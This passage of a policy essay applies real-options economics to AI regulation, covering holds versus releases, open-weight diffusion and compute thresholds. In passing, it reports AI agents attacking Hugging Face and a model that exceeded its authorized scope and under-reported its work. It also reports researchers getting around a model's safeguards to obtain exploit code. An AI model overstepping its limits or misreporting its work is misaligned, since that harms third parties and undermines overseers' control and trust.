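The release example can include both problems if one adds three probabilities:

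- s is the chance that a harmful release stays in place after its harm is known.
- r is the chance that a hold stays in place when the government ought to lift it.
- q is the chance that the truth is known before the second period.

As before, the model brings a gain of 10 per period with probability 0.8 and a loss of 30 with probability 0.2.

Suppose the government imposes a hold. It gains nothing in the first period. With probability q it then learns the truth and wants to release the model only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8, on average. With probability 1 − q it learns nothing and wants to release the model anyway, for an expected gain of 2. In either case it succeeds in lifting the hold with probability 1 − r. The value of a hold is therefore

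(1 − r) × [8q + 2(1 − q)] = (1 − r)(2 + 6q)

If the government allows the release instead, the expected gain in the first period is 2. Without news, the model stays in use and brings another 2 on average. With news, a harmless model stays in use, which is worth 8 on average, and a harmful one stays in use with probability s, which costs 0.2 × 30 × s, or 6s. The value of allowing the release is

2 + 2(1 − q) + q(8 − 6s) = 4 + 6q(1 − s)

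Setting s and q to 1 and r to 0 gives the values of 8 and 4 from the original example. The table shows how other values change the result.

| s | r | q | Hold | Allow | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 4 | Hold |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8.8 | Allow |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 4 | Allow |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 5.0 | Hold |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | Allow |

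If the truth is certain to come out and the government can always lift a hold, allowing the release is better whenever s is below one third, because the government can then usually withdraw a harmful model and keeps the first period's expected gain. If a release is permanent but a hold can always be lifted, holding is better only when q exceeds one third.

A hold is the better choice, in general, when

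6qs > 2 + r(2 + 6q)

The left side is the expected loss that a hold would prevent but a later recall would not, which corresponds to Pindyck's sunk benefit. The right side is the 2 that the government gives up in the first period by holding, plus its expected loss from the chance that the hold gets stuck.

Better information no longer always favours a hold. Raising q increases the value of holding by 6(1 − r) per unit and the value of allowing by 6(1 − s), so a higher q favours a hold only if s is larger than r. If a rule is more likely to get stuck than a release, the prospect of learning more is a reason to allow the release, because the government can correct that choice more easily. With these payoffs, a hold is never better when s and r are equal, since it also gives up the first period's gain.

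### Three obstacles to withdrawing a harmful model

The value of s depends on several different things that can go wrong, and experts on one of them may overlook the others. Someone may have copied the model or reproduced what it can do, so that the capability has spread (a). The legal instrument may no longer work, for example because developers need less compute than the threshold in the law (b). Or the government may have the evidence and a working instrument and still not act (c). A harmful release comes to an end only if none of these happens. If they are independent, the chance of that is (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c), so

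s = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

If each obstacle has a probability of 0.15, s is 1 − 0.85³, or about 0.39. With certain news and a hold that the government can always lift, holding is worth 8 and allowing about 7.7. With only one of the three obstacles, s would be 0.15, and with two it would be about 0.28. Both are below one third, so the government should allow the release in those cases. Someone who considered only whether a model can be recalled, and correctly put the risk at 15%, would therefore wrongly allow the release when all three obstacles are present.

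But holding has only a very small advantage in this case. The advantage disappears if the chance that the hold gets stuck is above about 4%, or if the chance of learning the truth in time is below about 86%.

Independence is also a strong assumption. If the three obstacles always occurred together, s would be only 0.15, and if they never coincided, it would be 0.45. One obstacle may cause another, because a slow government gives a capability more time to spread. A government that fails to act on bad news may also fail to act on good news. If the 15% chance of inaction also applied to lifting a hold, r would be 0.15, a hold would be worth only 6.8, and allowing the release would be better. Evidence that governments are slow is therefore not, by itself, an argument for restricting AI early.

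### What the example leaves out

The example offers only two choices, but a legislature can also require reports, limit the number of users or allow a release under conditions. Pindyck modeled a government that chooses how much to cut emissions, with each further ton costing more to eliminate than the last. Waiting was better by $68 million when the first ton cost $4,000, but acting now was better by $76 million when it cost $1,000. Cheap first steps can therefore be worth taking now even if a complete ban is not. A temporary measure may be better still. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests, based on simulations, that a temporary carbon tax may be preferable to a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility.

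Companies can also change what they do before a rule exists because they expect it. Dijkstra and van Soest found that when the government will soon know how harmful a pollutant is, higher expected damage can be a reason to set a lower tax today, provided companies face similar investment costs. The prospect of a high tax later already encourages companies to buy equipment, and a high tax now might lead too many of them to buy it before anyone knows whether they need it. In the release example, by contrast, the developer does what the government decides.

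The values of 8 and 4 also depend on the government controlling the only such model in the world. If another company or country releases an equally capable model during the hold, the hold prevents less harm, and the public may still lose some of the benefits of the delayed model.

The example's most serious omission is a catastrophe in the first period. It treats a harmful release as a loss of 30, after which the government learns from its mistake and tries to withdraw the model. Some writers on AI fear a disaster that leaves nobody able to correct anything. In that case, releasing the model would be an irreversible mistake even if the developer could have switched it off at any time.

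The conditions most favourable to allowing the release are s = 0, r = 0 and q = 1, which make it worth 10, compared with 8 for a hold. Suppose the release also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in the first period, which a hold would prevent. The hold is then better if the catastrophe would do more than 2,000 in harm, or 200 times the benefit of a harmless model in one period. Nobody knows whether one in a thousand is close to the right figure, and finding out from experience would mean taking the risk.

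Narain and Fisher model a catastrophe after which welfare is zero forever. Nobody can adjust after learning that it has happened, so waiting for that news has no option value. If the probability of the catastrophe does not depend on what people do, the risk works like a higher discount rate, because future welfare is worth less if it may never arrive. If pollution raises the probability, cutting emissions has the further benefit of making the catastrophe less likely.

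## Whether declining to regulate counts as waiting

In the release example, the government waits by holding a model back. Some opponents of new AI laws apply the same theory to a legislature that passes nothing while companies keep releasing models.

### Rinehart's argument

Will Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart 2025) starts from the "pacing problem", the growing gap between fast technology and slow law. Rinehart thinks a widening gap is often a reason to wait, although many people conclude from it that the law should hurry. A legislature that changes its rules for every innovation, he argues, will get some of them wrong. In his view regulators hold a real option, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know what needs regulating. He concludes that when they value a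 new rule, they should count the flexibility they would lose as well as the rule's immediate benefits and costs.

The bills he had in mind came from the states. In a longer article, *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* (2025), he cites a count of 636 state AI bills in 2024 and another 444 pending before the end of January 2025. He particularly criticizes two bills, from Texas and Virginia, that dealt mainly with discrimination by software that helps make important decisions about people. The Texas bill would have required companies to update their compliance documents whenever they substantially modified a model. Dean Ball, another policy analyst whom Rinehart quotes, pointed out that developers of frontier language models make such modifications almost monthly.

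To support his position, Rinehart also claims that AI companies already face plenty of law, including consumer protection, anti-discrimination law and more than 500 federal documents on AI. He adds that for existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, "detection is more important than prevention", but he does not argue for this.

### What counts as waiting in the land model

In Fisher's version of the land model, a planner who waits leaves the land undeveloped in the first period. Arrow and Fisher accordingly concluded that efficient policy will generally involve "some restriction of the activity". Suppose instead that a private company owns the valley, and the planner is only deciding whether to pass a zoning law. If she delays, the company can build its dam in the meantime. She can still pass the law later, but by then there may be no wild valley left to protect.

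So there are two options, and different people hold them.

| | Option to regulate | Option to release a model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The legislature | The developer |
| What exercising it means | Adopting a rule, which makes companies and agencies spend money they cannot recover | Releasing the model, possibly beyond recall |
| What waiting preserves | The choice of a better rule, or of none | The choice of never releasing the model |
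| What waiting lets go | Protection in the meantime, and perhaps the chance to act before copies spread | The model's benefits in the meantime |

While the legislature keeps its option, the developer can exercise the other one, and that may make the legislature's option worth much less.

Rinehart also mentions a downside of waiting for companies. While a regulator keeps its option to act open, they face regulatory uncertainty, which is why large technology firms often ask for federal rules. But he argues that a badly designed state law could leave them worse off than no law.

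His argument works under some conditions. In the release example with both irreversibilities, waiting in his sense means allowing the release. A hold that could never be lifted (r = 1) would be worth nothing, whereas allowing the release would be worth at least 4. The Texas and Virginia bills come closer to this case than rules on frontier AI do, because a court can order a lender to compensate someone it unfairly refused, and the lender can stop using the software.

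The claim about detection is harder to defend. Under the same formula, allowing the release is worth 4 + 6q(1 − s), where q is the chance of learning the truth in time and s is the chance that a harmful release stays in place. If s is 1, the value is 4 however good the detection is, because nobody can act on what they find. Detection helps only if it happens before release or if the government can still withdraw the model. Testing before release could well be more useful than a ban, but testers need access to the model, which the developer may refuse unless a law requires it.

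Six months earlier, Rinehart himself had read the theory as favouring caution. In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024), he credits Arrow and Fisher with formalizing the precautionary principle, then raises two objections. One is that society goes without the innovation during a delay. This is true, but the release example already includes that loss as the expected gain of 2 forgone in the first period under a hold.

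Rinehart also objects that this research assumes risk neutrality, and he would like society to tolerate more risk. But to be more tolerant than a risk-neutral government, society would have to prefer a gamble to getting its average outcome for certain. He argues, as an example, that if advanced AI reduces mortality, people should accept even large existential risks. That is mainly a claim about the size of the benefits, and large enough benefits can justify an immediate release.

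### Options that lose value during the wait

A call option on a share loses value when the company pays a dividend, because the money goes to the shareholders and the share price usually falls by about the same amount. The option also loses value as its expiry date approaches, because there is less time for the price to rise.

Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, values patents in the same way. A drug company can delay launching a patented product, but it loses a year of protected sales for each year it waits. If the patent has n years left, he treats the yearly cost of delay as a dividend of 1/n.

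A rule, too, can be useful for only a limited time. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule on models with strong hacking abilities would be useful for four years, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability and the rule would eventually miss most of them. Each year of delay would then lose a quarter of the rule's total benefit, and a two-year legislative process would lose half.

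The investment model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the payout rate is 25% instead of 4%, a firm should invest once the project's value reaches about 1.1 times its cost, rather than twice its cost. At 40% volatility, the threshold falls from 3.7 times the cost to about 1.4. These multiples are probably still too high, since the model assumes the option never expires. A legislature in this position would have some reason to wait, but it should adopt the rule once the expected benefits moderately exceeded the sunk costs.

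Nobody knows how long such a rule would stay useful. If it were 50 years, each year of delay would lose only 2% of the rule's value, and Rinehart's case for waiting would be much stronger.

### How much changes while a legislature deliberates

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the member states' governments in May, and it entered into force that August. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the full roll-out lasting until August 2028. The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. The original proposal had no category for these models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, so they did learn something from the delay.

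American states can be faster. California's SB 53 took effect within a year of its introduction. But legislators had already spent much of 2024 on an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Counting both attempts, California took just under two years.

AI systems improve a great deal in two years. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling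 time at 4.2 months, at an 80% success rate.

If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double six times during a two-year legislative process, a 64-fold increase. If the best models can complete tasks that take a person one hour when a legislature starts work, they will be able to complete tasks that take 64 hours, or eight working days, by the time its law takes effect. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The increase is about 11-fold if the horizon doubles every seven months, and nearly 300-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

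Extending this from today's models is risky. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Multiplying 16 hours by 64 gives about half a year of full-time work, which METR could not verify with those tasks. The factor also measures only task length, so a 64-fold increase does not necessarily mean that models will be 64 times as dangerous or useful.

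Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single index. As of September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 28 points in two years. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If the best score keeps rising at that rate, a legislature that takes two years to act will be dealing with models that differ from today's on this index by slightly more than GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.

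Such changes make waiting less informative than it is in the land model, where the planner studies the same land she will later decide about. A legislature that spends 2026 to 2028 studying the models of 2026 will have to guess how much of the evidence applies to their successors. But a legislature that acts now has a similar problem, because its rule will also apply to those successors.

Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at Victoria University of Wellington, gives the example in *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024) of early motoring laws that made a man with a flag walk in front of each car. Legislators were thinking of runaway horses, although a car is easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians got used to watching for the flag, so they were unprepared for faster cars once the flags were gone. Rapid progress is thus a good reason not to write detailed rules around the present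 models, but a weaker reason to have no rules. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, doesn't depend much on how a model works.

### Existing law and voluntary pauses

Companies are still subject to general law if a legislature passes no AI law. Lawfare's *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* agrees with Rinehart that existing statutes can often cover new technologies. Rinehart cites the Federal Trade Commission's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over unfair algorithms and the Department of Justice's win against Meta over biased housing advertisements. A company that expects to pay for harm under existing law has a reason to prevent it.

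Howell adds that developers have no interest in releasing something harmful, and had already created many tests before governments asked for them. She cites a Stanford count of 123 AI incidents in 2023, which is tiny compared with how often people used these systems. However, that count covers only recorded incidents, and the models of 2023 were much less capable than those of 2026.

Liability after the event works best when a court can identify the responsible party, that party can afford to pay, and money can repair the damage. Rinehart also lists the power to recall products, but no agency can recall a model that people have downloaded. Howell herself notes that developers of open-source models do not necessarily control who uses them later.

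Developers also sometimes stop voluntarily. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

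These decisions come closer to Arrow and Fisher's kind of waiting than a legislature does by declining to act. But each decision binds only one company, which also decides when it ends. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was on Xinhua's list of new models. A pause of a few weeks gives little extra time to a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

### Rules that let development continue

Most AI rules do not stop development either, so adopting one is not waiting in Arrow and Fisher's sense. Even the EU's rules leave companies largely free to train and test new models. In October the Commission began investigating incidents caused by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. Some lawyers doubted that the AI Act covers models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected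 the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Supporters of reporting duties therefore cannot simply use the land model's case for restraint. Only a measure that holds models back, such as a pause or a refused licence, corresponds to leaving the land undeveloped. The case for a reporting duty is that it costs little and gives the government information it can use later.

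The AI Act also gives the Commission powers that it can use in stages. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents from a provider, evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient, require corrections, and in serious cases restrict the model's availability in the EU. The Commission sent its first requests within a month of gaining these powers. It required more than 30 companies to account for missing summaries of their training data and asked others about safety and outside evaluation.

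Such a law may give a government more choices later than it would have had without one, although companies bear some sunk costs. The government can use those choices only if it has enough staff. The EU unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that governments need a long time to build this capacity, so those that wait until the uncertainty is resolved may start too late.

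### The burden of proof

Both sides of the debate over a bill have something to prove, because passing no law is not the same as leaving the land undeveloped. Supporters need to show that acting now is worth the loss of flexibility, and opponents need to explain what the legislature is likely to learn by waiting and why it will still be able to act on it. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay can also be better if the action is likely to become more beneficial, but warns that waiting can mean losing the chance to act.

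In *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, the Center for Growth and Opportunity recommends that agencies consider how easily they could revoke a rule, how uncertain its effects are, and what they would gain by postponing it. The Center generally favours using real options more widely in regulation because it thinks agencies rarely reverse their rules, but it accepts that a rule can be worth adopting immediately. In the draft guidance to which the Center was responding, the White House cautioned that postponing a rule may be especially damaging when the rule protects against irreversible harm.

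None of this puts the whole burden on developers. Howell describes the precautionary principle as allowing a new technology only if someone can guarantee that it will do no harm, or no more than a set amount. Option theory requires no such guarantee. In the release example, the government should allow a model with a 10% chance of being harmful, even though nobody can recall it after release and a hold would reveal whether it is harmful.

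The lack of reliable probabilities does not by itself justify either regulating or waiting. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that policymakers should not put off dealing with AI's risks merely because the risks are hard to quantify. A legislature that waits is also relying on a guess about those risks. But supporters of a particular bill still have to show that it would reduce the risks from the models that exist when it takes effect, and at an acceptable cost.

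## Which AI capabilities can be withdrawn after release

In the release example, a is the chance that a harmful release stays in place because the capability has spread before anyone knows about the harm. It depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw the model and partly on whether another company's model can do the same thing.

### From unreleased models to published methods

A developer has the most control over a model it has not released. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to exceed its authorized scope. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026 (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model also fell short on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Shelving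 the model was easy because no customer had come to rely on it. However, Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the company is still refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6.

Even an unreleased model can do damage. According to Fortune (2026), one such OpenAI model, which the company has not publicly named, played a key role in the July attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. Deactivating the model prevents it from doing more damage but does not undo the break-in.

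A developer can also switch off a closed model that is already on the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the model, because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent the model a short message about once a minute. It got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message a minute later. Anthropic had therefore taken less than five hours to withdraw a model that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

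The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. A developer can therefore withdraw some of a closed model's capabilities and leave the rest in use.

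However, the order removed very little of the capability that had worried the government. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models on the exploit task, every one it tried could do it, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the capability had spread before Fable 5 existed.

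A closed model becomes harder to withdraw once other businesses have built it into their work. Fable 5 was an easy case because customers had used it for only three days and the error message referred them to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Even so, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) warned companies not to expect a simple return to business as usual, because the safeguards and terms of access had changed. A bank that had relied on a model for two years would have to find and test a replacement, and might press the government to leave the model alone. The developer could still switch the model off, but customers would keep the work they had already done with it, and attackers would still know about any software flaws they had found with it.

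If someone steals the weights, the developer can switch off its own copies but not the thief's. The police might seize the stolen files if they find them before the thief passes them on. A thief may well want to keep the files secret, in which case fewer people would have the model than if the developer had published it. But those people could remove the safeguards, and nobody else would see what they did with the model. Preventing theft is therefore much more useful than trying to reverse it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the saved versions of the model.

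A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor misuse, improve the safeguards or control who has access. When OpenAI delayed its own open model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave as a reason that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI published the weights the following month.

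A government can still make an open model harder to use. Many people run these models through hosting companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI, and a government could order the hosts in its jurisdiction to stop. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. These measures would not stop users with suitable hardware of their own, and a given level of capability requires less hardware over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

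A published method is even harder to withdraw, because researchers who have read it can use it to train the same capability into their own models. They still need data, engineers and compute, so a method usually spreads a capability more slowly than a model file does. Keeping the method secret may not stop the capability from spreading. OpenAI did not publish how it trained its o1 model, yet by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI.

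### How quickly open models catch up

Even if a developer keeps its weights safe, someone else may publish an open model that is just as capable. Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model with a similar score and comparing release dates. In May 2026, Epoch AI used its general capabilities index to put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points, which is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A rival estimate, *How far behind are open models*, uses 17 tests and finds a longer lag on the private ones.

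| Estimate | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capabilities | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
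| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The private tests may be the better guide, since developers cannot easily train their models to do well on questions they have not seen. It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking tasks through most of 2025, so its newer estimate of 4 to 7 months suggests that open models are catching up. However, *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has grown since January 2025.

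AISI's estimate comes from two open models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In the simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also warns that its results cover only hacking. The results don't predict whether open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

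Some early evidence comes from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which describes joint tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They asked the model to attack 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. But in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack. Only four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated attack before, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. An average lag behind closed models can therefore be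 misleading about a particular skill, because some skills spread within a few months and others take much longer.

Open developers can catch up partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They need only ordinary access to the stronger model, so they can distill even a closed release, and switching the model off later does not retrieve the answers they have collected. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that fear of distillation is one reason the leading American companies do not publish even their older models. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind frontier US models at exploiting software flaws. One possible reason is that closed developers block many requests about hacking, which leaves few good answers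 to train on.

Whether a government should allow a closed model depends partly on how the capability would spread. Holding the model back will delay open developers if they rely on copying its answers. If they would have developed the capability anyway, holding it back prevents much less harm and still deprives the public of the model's benefits. We can't determine from release dates alone how much of open developers' catching up comes from copying and how much from independent work.

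### The American decision to monitor first

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of whether the government should restrict open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (July 2024) found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, track how far open models lag behind closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risks increased.

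NTIA considered only the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add to that already posed by closed models and other technologies. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's view that this risk would be extremely difficult to quantify even with perfect predictions of how capable future models would be.

NTIA chose to learn first, in Rinehart's sense of waiting. This preserved the option to restrict future models, but not to withdraw models that companies published in the meantime. NTIA warned that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might emerge only after developers had built or released the models.

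Open models have improved a lot since then. On Epoch AI's index, the November 2024 version of OpenAI's closed GPT-4o scores 129. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152, slightly more than GPT-5.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the federal government has still not restricted open weights. In August 2026 the White House completed guidelines under which companies voluntarily submit their most capable closed models that are state of the art at hacking for testing before release. The guidelines exempt American open-weight models, according to the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026).

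The exemption is strange under option theory, because a test before release is most valuable when nobody can recall the model afterwards. It makes more sense if open models always trail closed ones, since testers will then usually have seen a dangerous capability in a closed model first. Open models would no longer trail if an American company released one at the frontier.

The American government still monitors open models, including Chinese ones. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though well behind the strongest closed American models. The joint results for Kimi K3 appeared four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. That was early enough to warn defenders, but the government had no direct way to stop a Chinese company from publishing them.

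### The case for open release

Restricting open weights would also have drawbacks. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model. Researchers, including some at AISI, need access to weights for some safety research. Open models also tend to be cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6, a closed model, and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, an open one. The Manhattan Institute attributes the low prices to competition among the many companies able to host the same model.

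The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are currently the greater risk because they would harm innovation and liberty. Large enough benefits can justify an irreversible release, as the release example showed.

Supporters of open release also point out that the added risk may be small, because one more model makes little difference if criminals can already get the same help from another. This argument is good for a single release but weaker for a series, since each new open model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last even though the whole series adds a lot of risk. The argument is also weaker when the other model is closed, because closed models have safeguards that their users cannot remove. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open models, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers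 just asked again.

Another argument is that defences improve while capabilities spread. Defenders with access to the best closed models have several months to find and fix flaws before attackers can get similar help from an open model. Defenders can also use open models, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's agents attacked the company, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

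Publishing a fix for a security flaw can help attackers until users receive it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

Better defences reduce the harm a capability does without making it less widespread. In the release example, they therefore lower the loss of 30 but leave *a* unchanged. Suppose nobody can withdraw the model, everyone knows the truth by the second period, and defenders have halved the harm by then. Releasing the model immediately is then worth 2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7, compared with 8 for holding it. Immediate release is better only if defenders prevent more than two thirds of the second-period harm.

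### How likely a capability is to have spread

For an open-weight model, a is close to 1 almost from the day of publication. It might be lower if very few people had downloaded the model, or if the model needed hardware so expensive that a government could stop most of its use through the hosting companies. But in general, evidence that an open-weight model is harmful comes too late to withdraw it and can only influence decisions about later models.

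For a closed model, *a* depends on how long the harm takes to be discovered. As a rough illustration, suppose that an open model catches up after 4 to 10 months, with every time in that range equally likely. If the government learns of the harm within four months, *a* is close to zero, unless someone has stolen the weights. It rises to one third after six months, one half after seven, and close to 1 after ten. In the release example, a hold was the better choice when *a* was above one third, assuming that the news was certain and the hold could be lifted without difficulty. If the spread of the capability were the only obstacle to withdrawing it, the government should allow a closed model as long as it expected to discover any serious harm within about six months.

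This estimate may be too high, because some open developers would have reached the capability even if the closed model had been held back. It may also be too low for a single dangerous skill, which can spread faster than the average. In an extreme case, the skill is available before the release. If Anthropic's tests are right, the help that worried the government was already available from older models, so holding back Fable 5 would not have kept anyone from getting it.

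## How better algorithms weaken regulation based on computing power

A government that learns of a dangerous capability can act on it only if its laws cover the models that have it. The main laws on frontier AI cover models based on how much compute developers used to train them. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model today may miss many dangerous models in a few years.

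### Why governments count compute

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build a model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but compute requires physical chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes four properties that make compute useful to regulators. It is detectable, because a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a data centre that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to deliver chips, and it is easy to measure. Finally, only a few companies design and manufacture the most advanced chips, so a government has few suppliers to supervise.

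A developer can also estimate a model's training compute in advance, but nobody can test what the model can do until it exists. A high threshold affects very few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a handful can do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, which keeps the burden on the industry low.

### The thresholds in law

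The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. GPT-4's training run was the first to exceed this threshold, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

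California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California requires every developer above the threshold to report incidents and publish a short report on each new model. Only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue need a safety framework, which must cover catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

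New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's more closely. The state had used compute to decide which developers counted as large, but the amendment replaced this with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that large developers will also have to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to pay for the office that oversees them.

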